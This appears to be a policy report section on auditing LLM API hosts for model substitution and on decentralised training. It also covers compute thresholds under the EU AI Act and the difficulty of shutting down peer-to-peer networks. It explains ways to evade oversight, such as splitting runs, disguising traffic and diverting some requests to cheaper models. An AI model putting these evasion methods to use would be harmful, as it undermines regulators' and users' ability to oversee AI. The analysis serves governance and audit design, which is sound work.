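An audit describes a service only at the time of the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months, looking for sudden shifts in the reported next-token probabilities. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nobody outside the companies could confirm them. When the researchers asked, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

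Many services don't report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore looks for inputs where even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, and monitors only those. According to the paper, this costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the text of the answers. This makes it affordable for an inspector to check repeatedly whether earlier safety tests are out of date.

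A host could also use the cheaper model for only some requests, an evasion strategy examined in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). If a host diverts one request in ten, a set of 40 one-word answers will contain about four from the substitute, and the other 36 will probably still point to the claimed model. *API-TAIL* tests for this by randomly mixing in a second model's answers. If the substitute refuses less often, diverting even a small share of requests could do harm.

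How reliable the market appears also depends on the test method. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) used 12 fixed contexts and rejected all six third-party routes it tested, but passed the official one. Parikh found the claimed model at 92 of 96 endpoints. Both results can be right, because a host may run the named model and still produce a measurably different mix of answers. We think checking whether the host runs the claimed model, as Parikh did, is the better first test for fraud. An inspector who wants to apply safety results from one service to another needs the stricter comparison of answers, and should then look for the cause of any difference.

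### The missing image and sound audits

As far as we know, none of these audits sent an image or a recording. The company that develops Kimi has published a test kit that does send images. Its announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, explains that users had reported unexpectedly low benchmark scores from other hosts, and that many cases came from wrong sampling settings. The kit includes OCRBench, a five-minute check on reading text in images, and MMMU Pro, which tests whether the host prepares pictures correctly. Kimi's own service scored 91.0 on OCRBench and 78.8 on MMMU Pro. The announcement gives no scores for other hosts, although Kimi plans a public leaderboard.

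A drop in these scores could reveal a host that shrinks every picture too far, but probably not one that occasionally crops out the part of a mushroom that shows it is poisonous. Gao and colleagues' test could be more sensitive, since it compares whole answers and does not require text prompts. An auditor could send the same photographs to a host and to a private copy of the weights, then compare the descriptions. The audit would still not identify the faulty component, but it would cover the encoder and the image preparation, which text prompts bypass.

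### Models trained over the internet

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in a decentralised run on about a trillion tokens of text. Thirty independent contributors supplied the computers, and up to 14 groups of GPUs on three continents worked at once. The company published the weights, intermediate versions, data and code, so an inspector can apply any of the methods for complete models.

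Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that models trained in a decentralised way scored lower on benchmarks than others of similar size, though the developers mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that used contributed computers only for its later training, seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but Kryś and colleagues couldn't tell whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect returned to a single cluster of 512 GPUs to train INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters.

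Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, is larger than INTELLECT-1 and more open. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and contributors could join without approval. Its developers also published the weights. Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run followed in June and split the layers between participants. The company 0G has announced a run with 107 billion parameters, but its own claim shouldn't count as independent evidence of what decentralised training can do.

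All of these models are text-only. Nobody has yet shown in a real run what happens when only some contributors have images, so the concern that filters will reject honest image-only parties still rests on simulations and arithmetic. The published results for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. We know of no tests of refusals or hidden backdoors published with either. Such tests would be especially useful for Covenant-72B, because its organisers couldn't choose who took part.

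### Compute thresholds and split training runs

Governments have tried to identify the riskiest models by the amount of computing used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that such rules rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

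A common estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For INTELLECT-1, this gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²², or 0.6% of the EU threshold. For Covenant-72B, it gives about 4.8 × 10²³, just under 5%. Both runs therefore fell below the threshold without any attempt at evasion.

Kryś and colleagues worry that developers could evade oversight by dividing a training run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies, just as criminals divide a large bank deposit into small ones. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an older language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which could in theory have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10²². By the same arithmetic, a run at the EU threshold would need 1,000 such jobs. The developer would still have the same legal duties if the jobs all trained one model, but each cloud company would see only a modest customer.

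Cloud companies could look for distributed training runs by checking customers' identities, adding up their chip-hours and monitoring which other computers they exchange data with. This works only if the companies share information. Kryś and colleagues also think a developer could disguise these exchanges by making them even less frequent than INTELLECT-1's. One proposed countermeasure would limit how fast chips can communicate outside an approved group. Ansari reports doubts about its long-term usefulness, because newer methods can train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

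Developers can also avoid the threshold without splitting anything. They could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. Or they could use more computing for each answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that samples or reasons many times. None of the threshold rules reviewed in the paper imposes any duty based on the computing used to produce answers.

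### Why large clusters still matter

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant because training over slow connections changes where the chips can be, but not how many a developer needs. Large companies can also copy any useful technique that volunteers invent, and they can afford chips with the fastest memory, which often makes up nearly half of the cost.

Volunteers might still assemble a great deal of hardware. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Protein simulations divide into independent pieces much more easily than training does, so that number doesn't directly show how large a model volunteers could train. But it suggests that the supply of willing contributors may not be the main limit.

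We find the case for large clusters persuasive for the most capable models, but less reassuring for models a few years behind. As training methods improve, a given ability needs less computing, so a volunteer run could later produce an ability that today requires a large cluster. Whether this is dangerous depends on how much such a model adds to what people can already download. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised training by this added risk, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if such training stays far enough behind.

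### Shutdown, privacy and power

Stopping a model is easier when few people can run it. Published weights already weaken this control, but Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users still takes expensive clusters, and a government can approach whoever owns them. A true peer-to-peer network would have no such owner. Ordering one participant to stop would accomplish little, because the other computers would reorganise and accept a replacement, which could get its instructions from any of them.

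Chips with built-in licences could restore some control. In one scheme Ansari describes, a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired, regardless of its owner or network. But such chips need more research, and older chips would keep working for years. Many countries would also object to letting a foreign government disable their computers. Ansari describes proposals that would require several governments to agree first, though nobody has worked out the details.

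The features that make these models hard to shut down also attract people who worry about a few companies controlling AI, because no company can take such a model away from its users. People who fear misuse more than concentrated power will weigh this differently, and the training runs so far provide little evidence for either view.

These runs also have not tested the claimed benefit of training on private data that stays with its owners. Kryś and colleagues give conversations, data from cars and CCTV recordings as examples. Because CCTV recordings are video, the benefit may be greatest for multimodal models. INTELLECT-1 was trained on text that anyone can download, which needs no such protection. If projects start to use private recordings, inspectors will be unable to check the training data as they can with INTELLECT-1.

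### Who has to answer for a shared model

The EU AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of free and open-source models can skip much of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

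When several developers build a model together, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that the group's coordinator will usually be the provider, though in some cases the group itself can be. For a run organised like INTELLECT-1, the coordinator would be Prime Intellect, and people who only lend their GPUs would probably owe no documentation. Runs without a coordinator are the hardest to shut down, and because they have no obvious provider, authorities would also find it hardest to get documents about them.

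The guidelines also address companies that modify someone else's model, for instance by adding an image encoder to an open language model and training the combination. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Connecting an existing encoder usually takes far less, so a company could add a modality, which often weakens refusals, without taking on a provider's duties for the model.

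The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. Once those rules apply, a company that supplies part of such a system will have to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This could help when one company runs the encoder and another runs the language model. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is itself a general-purpose model.

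None of this gives independent researchers a right to inspect a model. The Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint outside experts to do so, but everyone else depends on the provider's permission or on published weights. The documents also describe the model the provider released, which may not be the one a customer reaches. Complete documentation for Llama 4 Maverick, for example, would not have helped customers whose requests went to Gemma 4. Ansari's *Beyond Training* includes companies misstating which model they are running among the threats that rules for deployed models must address.
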